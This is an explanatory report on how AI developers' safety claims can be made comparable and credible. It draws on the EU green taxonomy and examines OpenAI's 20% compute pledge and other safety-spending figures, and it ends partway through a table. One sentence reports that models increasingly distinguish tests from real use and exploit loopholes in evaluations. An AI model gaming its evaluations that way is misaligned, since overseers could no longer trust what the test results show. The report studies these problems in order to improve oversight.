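# Comparable and Credible Safety Claims by AI Developers: Classification Standards and How They Are Gamed

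## What a safety claim is and what makes two claims comparable

A company that releases an advanced AI model usually reports that it tested the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that the model falls below some level of danger or has adequate safeguards. Governments, customers and journalists rely on these statements because few of them can run the tests themselves. But each developer picks its own tests, danger levels and wording, and outsiders often see the conclusion without the evidence. Researchers, standards bodies and legislators have responded with shared categories and reporting rules.

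Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each release a model and write that it "poses low biological risk", but they mean different things by "low" and rely on different tests. Alder gave its finished model, with the safeguards switched on, a multiple-choice virology exam. It uses "low" to mean that an untrained person could not make a known pathogen with the model's help. Birch took an earlier version of its model, removed the training that makes it refuse, and had forty biology students plan laboratory work, half with the model and half with only a search engine. It uses "low" to mean that the model gave the students little *uplift*, which is the improvement in a person's ability to do harm over what that person could do without the model.

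Both sentences can be true, but a reader can't use them to judge which model is more dangerous. Alder's model may have scored badly only because it refused to answer, in which case anyone who gets around the refusals would have a more capable model than the score suggests. Birch tested a version that its customers never received. Alder and Birch also define low risk differently. A model that helps biology students a great deal would fail Birch's standard but could still count as low-risk under Alder's. To rank the two models, someone would have to run the same test on both released versions and apply one definition of "low".

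Published numbers have the same problem. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, cites work by Chouldechova and colleagues on attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that differences in these rates between systems often came from how the testers measured them rather than from how good the attacks were.

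### The basic terms

A *safety claim* is a developer's published statement about how dangerous a model is, how well the model is safeguarded, or how much safety work the developer does. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the term more narrowly, to include only assertions that concern highly capable general-purpose models and are likely to inform governance, standards or purchasing. A developer's statement about the size of its safety team meets the broad definition but not theirs.

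Two claims are *comparable* when they use the same categories, measures and conditions, so that a difference between the claims reflects a difference between the developers. A claim is *credible* when outsiders can check it, or when the developer would lose a lot by making it falsely. For example, promising to pay a large penalty if an inspector finds the claim untrue costs an honest developer little, but would be very expensive for one whose claim is false.

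Claims can be comparable without being credible, and the reverse. Suppose Alder and Birch now give their models the same exam under the same rules and report scores of 31% and 44%. These claims are comparable, but if each company marked its own exam and nobody else saw the answers, the claims are not very credible. Either company could have run the exam ten times and published the most flattering result. Suppose instead that a government laboratory supervises Alder's original exam, a university supervises Birch's student trial, and both confirm the results. A reader can then believe both claims but can't use them to rank the models, because the two tests measure different things.

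A *classification standard*, or taxonomy, is a shared list of categories with rules for deciding what belongs in each. A standard for biological risk might specify the test, the model version and the result required for a "low" rating. A *disclosure rule* is a requirement to publish or file specified information in a specified form. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which examines rules on disclosing training data, identifies three ways such requirements fail: the required information does not serve the stated goal, nobody enforces the requirement, or the published information changes neither developers' behavior nor the public's understanding.

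*Gaming* means meeting the wording of a standard while defeating its purpose. If a rule covers only models above a certain amount of training computation, a company can train a small but dangerous model just under the threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues anticipate this in their proposal. They start from the legal thresholds in the European Union's AI Act (10²⁵ arithmetic operations) and California's SB 53 (10²⁶), but also cover any paper that reports a test for weapons uplift, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, regardless of the model's size or the test's result.

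### Where developers make their claims

Many safety claims appear in a *model report*, also called a system card or model card, which a developer publishes at release to describe a model's tests and risks. The format comes from academic proposals for structured documentation. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) explains that these proposals were meant to reveal hidden design decisions and limitations. A model report puts specific claims on the record, where critics can quote them back to the developer. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) points out that the report does not by itself verify a model's safety.

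A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Many frameworks set a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. The framework defines the threshold and the model report states whether the model reached it, so a reader needs both to understand a claim that a model is "below threshold". Companies also word their thresholds differently.

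### From a score to "safe enough"

"The model answered 62% of the virology questions correctly" is a *descriptive* claim, which can be confirmed or refuted by repeating the test. "The model is safe enough to release" is a *normative* claim, because it judges the result against a standard of acceptable danger. Establishing it takes more than repeating the test, because someone also has to show that test scores predict what people could do in a laboratory and that the pass mark is set at the right level.

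Vishwarupe and colleagues give reviewers a working rule for telling normative claims from descriptive ones. A claim counts as normative if it is used in the paper's abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue that a company may release a model, that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or that safeguards suffice. A score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, is descriptive unless someone uses it to support such an argument.

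Engineers in other high-risk industries write out the step from evidence to judgement as a *safety case*, a structured argument for an overall claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) sketches one for AI in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format used in aviation and other safety-critical industries. The top-level goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The level below lists the hazardous events that could cause such an impact, each with supporting goals and evidence. A critic can then challenge a single step, such as the inference from exam score to laboratory ability, which a bare claim of "low biological risk" leaves unstated.

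### Five types of claim and the missing evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims into five types and list what a checker would need for each type and what is usually missing. In the table below, red teams are testers who attack a system to find its faults, and jailbreaks are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals.

| Type | Example | Evidence a checker needs | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
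| Harmlessness test | The model refuses 94% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set | Requests, rules for judging answers, scoring guide, model version | Requests, instructions to raters, reason for the pass mark |
| Alignment improvement | Training on human feedback cut toxic output by 80% | Training settings, the reward model that scored answers during training, test procedure, the original model | Reward model and test procedure, almost always |
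| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no weapons uplift above the threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test set | Protocol and reason for the threshold, almost always |
| Controllability | A model trained on written principles refuses 99% of jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, principles, scoring guide, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring guide |
| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, testers' qualifications, scoring criteria | Clear account of the method; any testers from outside the company |

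Three of the five examples are percentages, which look descriptive. Under the paper's rule, they become normative only when a developer uses them to justify a decision. For example, "Refuses 94% of harmful requests" is a measurement when it appears in an appendix, but if the developer cites it to explain why it released the model, the developer is claiming that 94% is enough, and readers are entitled to ask why.

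### The evidential inversion, and whether secrecy excuses it

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in most of machine learning, the more consequential a claim is, the more strongly researchers expect to be able to rerun the work behind it. They find the reverse for safety claims and call this an *evidential inversion*. Their low-stakes example is a result on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, for which researchers share the code, the model and a fixed set of test images. Developers often release the prompts for a capability exam such as MMLU, but they give a summary statistic for a HarmBench pass rate, and some prose and no protocol for a red-team finding on weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues rate reproducibility as "near zero" for the conclusions about society-wide risk that shape government policy.

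These ratings are the authors' judgement, informed by outside transparency scores, but two audits counted claims. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims by 12 model creators and found that 21% could be directly verified from the published material. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment and found 38.1% of them well supported, compared with 26.3% of the safety claims alone. Much of Mahule's sample comes from Hugging Face, which hosts models from many kinds of publishers, so the safety figure applies only loosely to the largest companies, though it is consistent with the inversion.

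"Near zero" looks too strong for the best-documented releases. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the most cooperative disclosure currently observable. Key parts of the risk assessment were still redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims. That is a serious gap, but outsiders had much more information than a safety claim with no explanation.

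The natural defence of the pattern is that the most consequential tests contain the most dangerous material. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) lists security among the usual grounds for restricting outside access, alongside trade secrets and privacy. The security argument is sound for some of the withheld evidence, such as prompts that reliably draw weapons instructions out of a model or a working collection of jailbreaks, which would help an attacker. But developers often also leave out the reason for a threshold, the testers' qualifications, the model version and the margin of error, which would rarely help anyone build a weapon. Chaudhury found that the main obstacles to verification included missing access, incomplete descriptions of the test and ambiguous wording, the last of which security cannot justify.

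When material really is dangerous, a company can still show it to a few qualified people in confidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite medical ethics boards and classified peer review as precedents, and note that Anthropic already commits to giving outside reviewers private versions of its risk reports. They propose sorting claims into three tiers by how much a company can disclose. A company that could not show its evidence even in confidence would have to claim less. They concede that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies under review.

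Ordinary software is a useful check on the secrecy defence because its tests contain nothing hazardous. Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 fact sheets that vendors filled in for American local governments, on products such as permit-review tools and chatbots for residents. The form has 23 open questions, including one on performance. Twenty-one of the 39 sheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset. Vendors are evidently vague about results even when they have no hazardous material to protect.

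Openness does not guarantee that a test result is accurate. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so an outsider could rerun a test exactly and get the same misleading result.

### Why vague claims pay

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine vendors and ten public officials. Vendors often treated the fact sheet as an advertisement, and some feared that competitors would use public-records requests to obtain any details they disclosed. One vendor said of the company's methods, "that's our edge". Others had built their products on another company's model and could not answer questions about its training data. The buyer gets phrases such as "high accuracy" and cannot tell what the vendor measured or on what data.

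AI developers have a similar incentive to make vague safety claims, which give much of the same reassurance as precise ones at far less risk. A precise claim can turn out to be false, and rivals, regulators or courts can hold the company to it.

Careful companies suffer most when customers cannot tell carefully tested models from careless ones. Suppose a customer would pay 100 for a carefully tested model and 60 for a careless one, and knows that half the models on sale are careless. The customer will offer the average, 80. If a careful model costs 90 to develop and a careless one 50, the careful company loses 10 on each sale and the careless company earns 30. The careful company then cuts its testing or leaves the market, and the customer, now expecting only careless models, offers 60. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a car that turns out to be defective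 after purchase.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates such a market in a user study, with good and bad AI systems and different amounts of disclosure. It reports that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if low-accuracy labels reliably flag the bad systems. A badge that careless companies can also obtain would not help buyers tell which systems are safe. Danger is also harder to judge than accuracy. Consumers in the simulated market learn a system's quality by using it, but a customer could draft letters with a model for years without learning whether it would help somebody make a pathogen.

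### The word "safetywashing"

*Safetywashing* means presenting work or results as safety progress when they are mostly or entirely something else. Scholl (2022) proposed the word, by analogy with greenwashing, in a LessWrong forum post of the same name. His opening example was a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron. The preserve is cheap to maintain, but Chevron spent many millions on television advertising about it (Scholl warned that the story came from a book hostile to the company). His AI example was a start-up that trained models to operate other software and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". He did not claim to have settled the term's history, and a commenter recalled hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018.

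*Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, added a list of tactics, such as starting a safety team, featuring it in the press and giving it little power. One harm it describes follows from the economics above: a company that can get the label "safe" without doing the work has less reason to do it. A commenter objected that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, while nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the accusation could be used to attack anyone with a different view of the problem. The post's author agreed that this was a good point. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later used the word more narrowly, for safety benchmarks on which models improve mainly because they become more capable in general.

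Commenters in both forum threads also discussed remedies. Under Scholl's post, Dan Hendrycks, later one of Ren's co-authors, recommended a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces the risk of catastrophe. Another commenter expected box-ticking and feared that the form would push researchers with nothing to say about safety to say something anyway. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that people exploit vagueness and social influence more easily than specific questions, and that critics can at least challenge a written answer. Under the 2023 post, a commenter who had studied the Fair Trade movement warned that major companies' involvement in it seemed to have weakened existing standards and led to more weak certificates.

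## The European Union's green taxonomy: a classification of activities in use

Investors who want to support environmentally friendly businesses have much the same problem as readers of AI safety claims. Many funds and companies call themselves green by their own definitions, and few investors can check their claims. The most developed legal response is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2020/852* (2020), known as the Taxonomy Regulation, which sets out when a business activity counts as environmentally sustainable.

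The legislators wanted to curb *greenwashing*, which they defined as gaining an unfair advantage by marketing a financial product as environmentally friendly when it does not meet basic environmental standards. They also argued that when sellers mean different things by "sustainable", investors find it "disproportionately burdensome to check and compare different financial products". So they wanted to make green claims credible and comparable. The taxonomy is a good place to start because it has been tested more in practice than any standard for AI safety claims. Companies have reported under it for several years, a government and a manufacturer have challenged it in court, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has already rewritten parts of it.

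The taxonomy classifies activities rather than companies. An electricity company may run both wind farms and coal plants, and a single grade for the whole company depends on how the rater weighs one against the other. This is one reason commercial sustainability raters often disagree about the same company. Under the taxonomy, the wind farms and coal plants are classified separately, and the company reports what share of its business passed.

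### The test

Cedar, a hypothetical cement maker, wants to classify its newest plant. The plant has to pass every part of the test, so a good result on one part can't make up for a failure on another.

The taxonomy has six environmental objectives: limiting climate change, adapting to it, protecting water and marine resources, moving to a circular economy (one that keeps materials in use for as long as possible), controlling pollution, and protecting biodiversity and ecosystems. Cedar's plant must contribute substantially to at least one of these. Some activities contribute directly, as a wind farm does by generating renewable power. *Enabling* activities help others contribute, as a turbine factory might. *Transitional* activities have no feasible low-carbon alternative yet. They can qualify if their emissions match the best performance in their industry, they do not hold back cleaner alternatives,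 and they do not lock their owners into carbon-intensive equipment. Cedar would probably rely on the transitional provision, which the Commission later used to admit gas and nuclear power.

The plant must also do no significant harm to the other objectives. This check covers the plant's own operations and the life cycle of its product, from production through use to disposal. A low-carbon cement plant that badly polluted a river would fail the check.

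Cedar then needs *minimum safeguards*, which are procedures meant to keep the business in line with international guidelines on human and labour rights. This is the least strict part of the test because the law requires procedures rather than results. *EU definition of green finance*, which the Dutch research group SOMO published in 2019 during negotiations over the law, criticised the official expert group for describing the safeguards only in very general terms.

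Finally, the plant has to meet the *technical screening criteria* for cement, which turn the general wording into specific conditions. For example, a criterion might allow at most half a tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement (an invented figure). The law calls for numerical thresholds where possible and conditions in words otherwise. Writing these criteria takes a lot of drafting. According to SOMO, the expert group's draft of June 2019 had about 275 pages on the 67 activities it covered that could help limit climate change.

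The Commission writes the criteria with advice from the Platform on Sustainable Finance, a panel drawn from public bodies, business, civil society and universities. It issues them as *delegated acts*, detailed rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within four months, or six if either asks for more time. The law requires the Commission to base the criteria on "conclusive scientific evidence", but also to consider their effect on markets and the risk that existing assets lose their value. Political considerations are therefore built into the process, and an industry that wants a place on the list can legitimately argue its case.

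### Eligible and aligned

An activity is *eligible* if the taxonomy has criteria for it, and *aligned* only if it meets all of the taxonomy's requirements. The taxonomy has criteria for cement, so even the most polluting cement plant in Europe is eligible. *EU Taxonomy for sustainable activities*, a guide from the bank Santander, likewise counts finance as eligible whether or not the activity it funds meets the criteria.

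Suppose Cedar has a turnover of 100:

| Source of turnover | Amount | Eligible | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cement plant, which passes the test | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Older cement plants, which do not | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Businesses for which the taxonomy has no criteria | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 20 |

Cedar's aligned share is 20%. If it advertises "60% of our turnover is covered by the EU's green taxonomy", the claim is true, but many readers will think Cedar is three times as green as it is. The same mistake can inflate a fund's figure. A fund with half its money in Cedar and half in a company with no eligible turnover is 10% aligned, but a manager who used the eligible figures would get 30%.

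A low aligned share is weak evidence that a company harms the environment. Of the 80 that is not aligned, half comes from older plants that did not pass and half from businesses that nobody has assessed, which could be harmless or very damaging.

The European Union requires large companies to report the aligned share of their turnover, capital spending and operating spending, and a company can choose which of the three to advertise. If Cedar spends 10 on capital projects this year, including 7 on a second modern plant, it can truthfully claim 70% alignment while four-fifths of its sales remain unaligned.

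Without the capital spending figure, a polluting company that was rebuilding its plants would look the same as one that was doing nothing. The eligibility figure shows whether an aligned share of zero means that the company failed the test or that the taxonomy does not cover its business. These figures mislead mainly when a company quotes one of them alone. An AI developer can mislead readers in a similar way by saying, "We evaluated the model for biological risk under our safety framework." Like an eligibility figure, this statement identifies what the company looked at but leaves out the result.

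### Fund categories sold as labels

A separate law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2088* (2019), known as the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation, covers the sellers of funds. Its Article 8 applies to funds that promote environmental or social characteristics, and its Article 9 applies to funds whose objective is sustainable investment. Both are disclosure rules, and Article 8 sets out what sellers must tell their customers rather than how green a fund must be. Fund companies nonetheless began advertising "Article 8" and "Article 9" funds as if the numbers were grades.

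Article 8 means little as a grade. A manager who promises to consider companies' water use when choosing shares is promoting an environmental characteristic, so the fund can come under Article 8 even if none of its holdings is aligned with the taxonomy.

The Taxonomy Regulation extends the duty to report aligned shares to every fund marketed as promoting environmental characteristics, so that sellers can't avoid disclosure by advertising vaguer environmental virtues. This breadth is sensible, but the category can't also serve as a mark of quality because it includes evasive sellers' funds.

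The taxonomy partly corrects the misuse. An Article 8 fund that promotes environmental characteristics must publish its aligned percentage and state that the rest of its investments do not take the EU's criteria into account. Funds outside both articles must state that they do not use the criteria. The percentage appears in the fund's documents, so a buyer who sees only "Article 8" in an advertisement will miss it. National authorities supervise these fund disclosures, and member states must set penalties for breaches. The Taxonomy Regulation's penalty clause does not cover company reports such as Cedar's, whose enforcement depends on other law. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the interpretation and implementation of certain legal provisions* (2026), a guide to the reporting rules, notes that a proposal to amend the 2019 fund regulation is under review.

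### Gas, nuclear power and business jets

Companies and governments can also try to change the criteria. If an industry succeeds, its existing activities become aligned, and it can accurately report them as such without making its plants cleaner. An outside auditor will find nothing wrong with those reports.

Critics of the taxonomy think this happened with gas and nuclear power. SOMO reports that finance ministers were already divided over nuclear power in 2019. The Commission approved criteria for both energy sources in principle on 2 February 2022. According to European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2020/852*, the European Parliament did not object that July, despite opposition in its committees. In *EU Court upholds nuclear and gas green label, rejects Austria’s challenge*, the energy information company Enerdata attributes the decision to pressure from countries including France,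 Poland and Romania.

The Commission attached conditions, including several for nuclear power that EUbusiness lists: sites for low-level waste must already be operating, the country must have a detailed plan to open a site for high-level waste by 2050, and nobody may export the waste for disposal outside the EU. The regulation itself rules out power plants that burn solid fossil fuels such as coal, but not those that burn gas. Lobbying did not decide everything on the list. The Commission says the criteria it adopted in 2023, mostly for the objectives other than climate, follow its expert panel's recommendations to a very large extent.

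In January 2023 the Observatory Against Greenwashing, a coalition of experts and campaign groups, launched its own taxonomy. It copied the official criteria that the coalition thought robust and departed from the rest. The coalition objected to gas and nuclear power, and also to burning trees for energy and intensive logging. In BirdLife's *Independent Science-Based Taxonomy launched to save EU’s official list of green investments*, a spokesperson called the official taxonomy "another tool to deceive consumers".

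The coalition planned to sort all economic activities into green, amber and red. A red category would be a real improvement, since the official figures do not separate a harmful activity from one that nobody has assessed. The EU's legislators had seen this gap too and asked for later reviews to consider adding harmful activities. But a second taxonomy also recreates part of the original problem, because a gas company can be green on one list and not on the other, and investors again have to ask which definition a seller used. (The EU and China have gone the other way and mapped their lists onto each other in a Common Ground Taxonomy.)

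Austria, with Luxembourg's support, asked the EU's General Court to strike down the gas and nuclear criteria, while nine other countries backed the Commission. The court dismissed the case in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), the General Court reasoned that nuclear power has close to zero greenhouse gas emissions and that low-carbon alternatives such as renewables could not yet meet demand continuously and reliably at sufficient scale. It also accepted an approach that reduces emissions in stages while keeping supply secure, and held that the Commission did not have to consider uranium mining or the risk of sabotage. Leaving out mining fits poorly with the regulation's life-cycle language, although the court noted that the Commission had treated other forms of energy generation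 the same way.

The judges found only that the Commission was entitled to its view, so someone can accept the judgment and still think that gas should never count as green. EREF (2025), a renewable energy federation whose industry competes with gas and nuclear power for investment, called the ruling a "blank cheque for gas and nuclear". Energy Connects' *Nuclear, Gas Win EU Court Boost in Blow to Green Groups* describes activists' fear that both will now attract billions of euros in state aid and cheaper private finance.

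If a company separately reports how much of its aligned turnover comes from gas and nuclear power, an investor who rejects the official view can subtract that part. The European Commission's notice lists detailed disclosures of this kind as a feature of the original reporting rules, which companies could choose for the last time in their reports on 2025.

The court was less deferential when it ruled on business jets in June 2026. The Commission's criteria for aircraft manufacturing excluded business jets because of their high carbon dioxide emissions per passenger-kilometre compared with other means of transport. Dassault Aviation, a French company that makes such jets, sued and won. Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Rules on Taxonomy Criteria*, a law firm's commentary, sets out the court's main objections. The Commission had judged the manufacture of aircraft by emissions from flying them,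 assumed that trains and cars could replace business jets, and ignored the jets' ability to run on sustainable fuels while giving commercial aircraft that option.

The ruling annulled the whole section on aircraft manufacture, including the criteria for airliners. It also established that a company can sue over a classification that affects its reporting and its access to finance, so an industry that fails to persuade the Commission during drafting can try again in court. This right also benefits everyone else, because the Commission now has to give reasons that fit the activity it is classifying. The Commission decided not to appeal. Eunews' *Private jets and sustainability* (2026) quotes the financial services commissioner saying that an appeal "would most probably not be successful" and reports that the Commission plans to write a new section.

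### The simplification of 2025 and 2026

Companies complained more about the work involved than about particular classifications. Mondaq's *EU Taxonomy Overhaul* reports persistent criticism that the criteria, especially those on significant harm, are too complex and hard to apply. The Commission adopted simpler reporting rules in July 2025, and they came into force in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Omnibus Update*, the new rules cut required data points by about 64% for non-financial companies and 89% for financial ones. Companies may also skip assessing activities that together make up less than 10% of their turnover, capital spending or operating spending.

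Lighter reporting makes the figures less comparable. Suppose a second company, like Cedar, earns 20% of its turnover from aligned activities, but 8 of those 20 percentage points come from a small sideline. If it uses the new exemption and does not assess the sideline, it will report 12% while Cedar reports 20%, although the two are equally green.

The changes for banks have a larger effect. Banks report a *green asset ratio*, roughly the aligned share of their loans and investments. Under the new rules, they leave out money lent to companies that have no duty to publish sustainability reports. Take a bank with 100 in loans, of which 40 went to such companies and 6 of the other 60 are aligned. Its ratio would have been 6% under the old rules. Under the new rules it is 6 out of 60, or 10%, without any new green loans. The change is defensible, because a bank can hardly establish that a borrower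 is aligned if the borrower publishes no figures. But for reports on 2025, each bank could choose between the old and new rules, so two identical banks could publish 6% and 10%. The European Commission tells companies to state which rules they used, and lets them recalculate the previous year's figures for comparison.

Financial companies can also opt out of detailed reporting until the end of 2027 by declaring that they claim no aligned activities. A bank that tells customers or the public it finances aligned activities loses this exemption and has to publish the full figures. This is a good safeguard against claiming alignment without evidence, but it appears to have a gap. A bank that advertises "climate-friendly lending" without mentioning the taxonomy has made no claim of alignment, so it seems to keep the exemption.

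The Commission then amended the criteria themselves, announcing the changes on 26 November 2026 in *Commission adopts amended criteria to simplify the EU taxonomy* (2026). The changes must still get past the Parliament and the member states' governments, and are to apply from 1 January 2028, according to *9 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda* in the Swedish environmental magazine Miljö & Utveckling. The same magazine's *EU förenklar taxonomin* reports that companies will be able to use existing environmental permits as evidence that they meet the water criteria. Some transport and service activities will no longer have to meet the chemical criteria, because companies do not always know which chemicals are involved.

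The Commission says it aims to simplify the rules without lowering environmental ambition. That is plausible for permits, since a public authority has already examined the plant. It is less plausible for the chemicals, because the possible harm is unchanged and the companies concerned no longer have to show that they avoid it.

### What the reported figures measure

Capital investment in aligned activities has reached €1.2 trillion since 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny*. Companies have evidently used the classification on a large scale. It is harder to tell from this total how much the taxonomy changed. Some of the money would have gone to the same projects anyway, since even a wind farm planned before 2020 can be aligned. Without total capital investment for the same years, a reader also can't tell whether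 the aligned share is large or growing.

Reported alignment also depends on paperwork. According to Miljö & Utveckling, the Commission explains its revision by saying that companies have been reporting much lower alignment because they could not document that they met every criterion. Two identical plants can therefore get different results if one owner keeps better records. If the revised criteria take effect in 2028, companies will be able to prove compliance more easily, and reported alignment will probably rise even if no plant gets cleaner. A fair test of whether European companies are becoming greener will have to apply the same criteria to data from before and after the change.

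The investment total does not show whether misleading claims have become rarer, because a company can build wind farms and still exaggerate its record. To find out, researchers would have to compare what funds and companies advertised with what they owned and did, both before and after the rules, ideally using similar firms outside the rules as a comparison group. The taxonomy at least makes this check easier, because Cedar's annual report shows the 20% even if its posters say "60%".

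## What counts as safety work: claims about money, computing power, staff and research

Cedar's aligned share of 20% has a definite meaning because EU rules fix which turnover counts as green and which total to divide it by. AI developers also publish percentages and headcounts to show how much they devote to safety, but they have no shared list of what counts as safety work. The best-documented case is a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

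### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team that would work out how people could control a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than humans. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.

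The pledge covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so chips it acquired later did not enlarge the promise. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the full pledge would be only 2% of the new total. The purpose was also narrow, since OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to" its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. OpenAI was less definite about who would get the compute. The opening summary introduced the team and dedicated the compute "to this effort", while a later paragraph said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute.

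Other people soon repeated the pledge without its qualifiers. A newsletter, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #14*, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", which sounds like a fifth of everything the company had. A year later five US senators asked about the pledge in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), and the wording changed again in the replies:

| Statement | Share of what | Spent on | Period |
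|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured by that date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | None given |
| OpenAI's reply, July 2024 | Compute it "had secured" | AI safety, across the company | "Multi-year" |
| Post by chief executive Sam Altman, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts, across the company | None given |

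BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that OpenAI had promised in its reply to keep allocating 20% to "safety-related research over multiple years". Altman's post, which appears in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, gave the figure as "at least 20%". Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* gave it as "up to 20%", which changes the minimum to a maximum.

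OpenAI told the senators that the pledge had always covered the whole company rather than one team. That is partly right, since the announcement never reserved all the compute for Superalignment. But "safety efforts" is a much wider category than superintelligence alignment. Training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests would probably count under the 2024 wording, even though in 2023 OpenAI had listed the safety of current products as separate work.

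### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and the company reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to the promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the ordinary research budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between those reviews.

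OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. His sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". According to an April 2026 summary in the newsletter Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation put the team's share of computing power at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

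These reports are good evidence that OpenAI kept the team short of computing power, but not that it broke the pledge as worded. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023. The pledge could mean 20 units in each of the four years (80 unit-years in total), 5 units a year (20 in total), or 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A team getting 1–2% is far behind under the first two readings and on schedule under the last. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could answer any complaint before then by pointing to the time left. Alignment work by other teams would also count, and the reports contain little about it.

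Checking the pledge would have required the total for July 2023 in a stated unit, a schedule by year, a list of the projects that counted, and records of what each project used. The unit matters because an hour on an old chip does less work than an hour on a new one, so a share measured in chip-hours would overstate the computing power for safety if a company gave its safety researchers the old hardware. If OpenAI wanted to hide its total from rivals, an auditor could have seen it in confidence and published only the percentage.

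The senators asked OpenAI to state what percentage of its computing it was giving to safety research only if it did not plan to honour the pledge. OpenAI said that it did plan to, so the question no longer applied. It would have been better to ask for the percentage in either case.

### Claims about staff and money

Headcounts, like compute figures, can combine safety work with other work. Anthropic said in August 2026 that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Security can include protecting a model from theft, which matters a great deal if the model is dangerous, while reliability often means keeping a service running. If 110 of the 150 engineers went to reliability (an invented figure), the statement would still be true. A reader would want to know how many engineers moved to each category, how long the move will last, and how many engineers did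 this work before.

Critics' figures need definitions too. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had gone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of work. The figure depends on who counted as AGI safety staff, and on whether a Superalignment researcher reassigned to another team still counts.

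For money, the denominator is becoming easier to find. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its prospectus gave computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If a company with costs of that size spent $100 million on computing for alignment research, it could call this 1.1% of its computing bill. If only $2 billion of the bill went on research and the rest on serving customers, it could also call it 5%. (The $100 million and the $2 billion are invented.)

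Money for good causes can also be mistaken for safety spending. The same month, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for the "public good", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund could pay for charitable donations and for help with the effects of AI on jobs. These may be excellent uses of the money, but they do not make a model less dangerous and do not belong in a total for safety research.

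*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Whether a company meets such a target depends heavily on which spending it may count.

### One budget, two percentages

Alder, the hypothetical AI developer from the start of the report, has 100 units of research computing for the year. All figures here are invented.

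| Activity | Units | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
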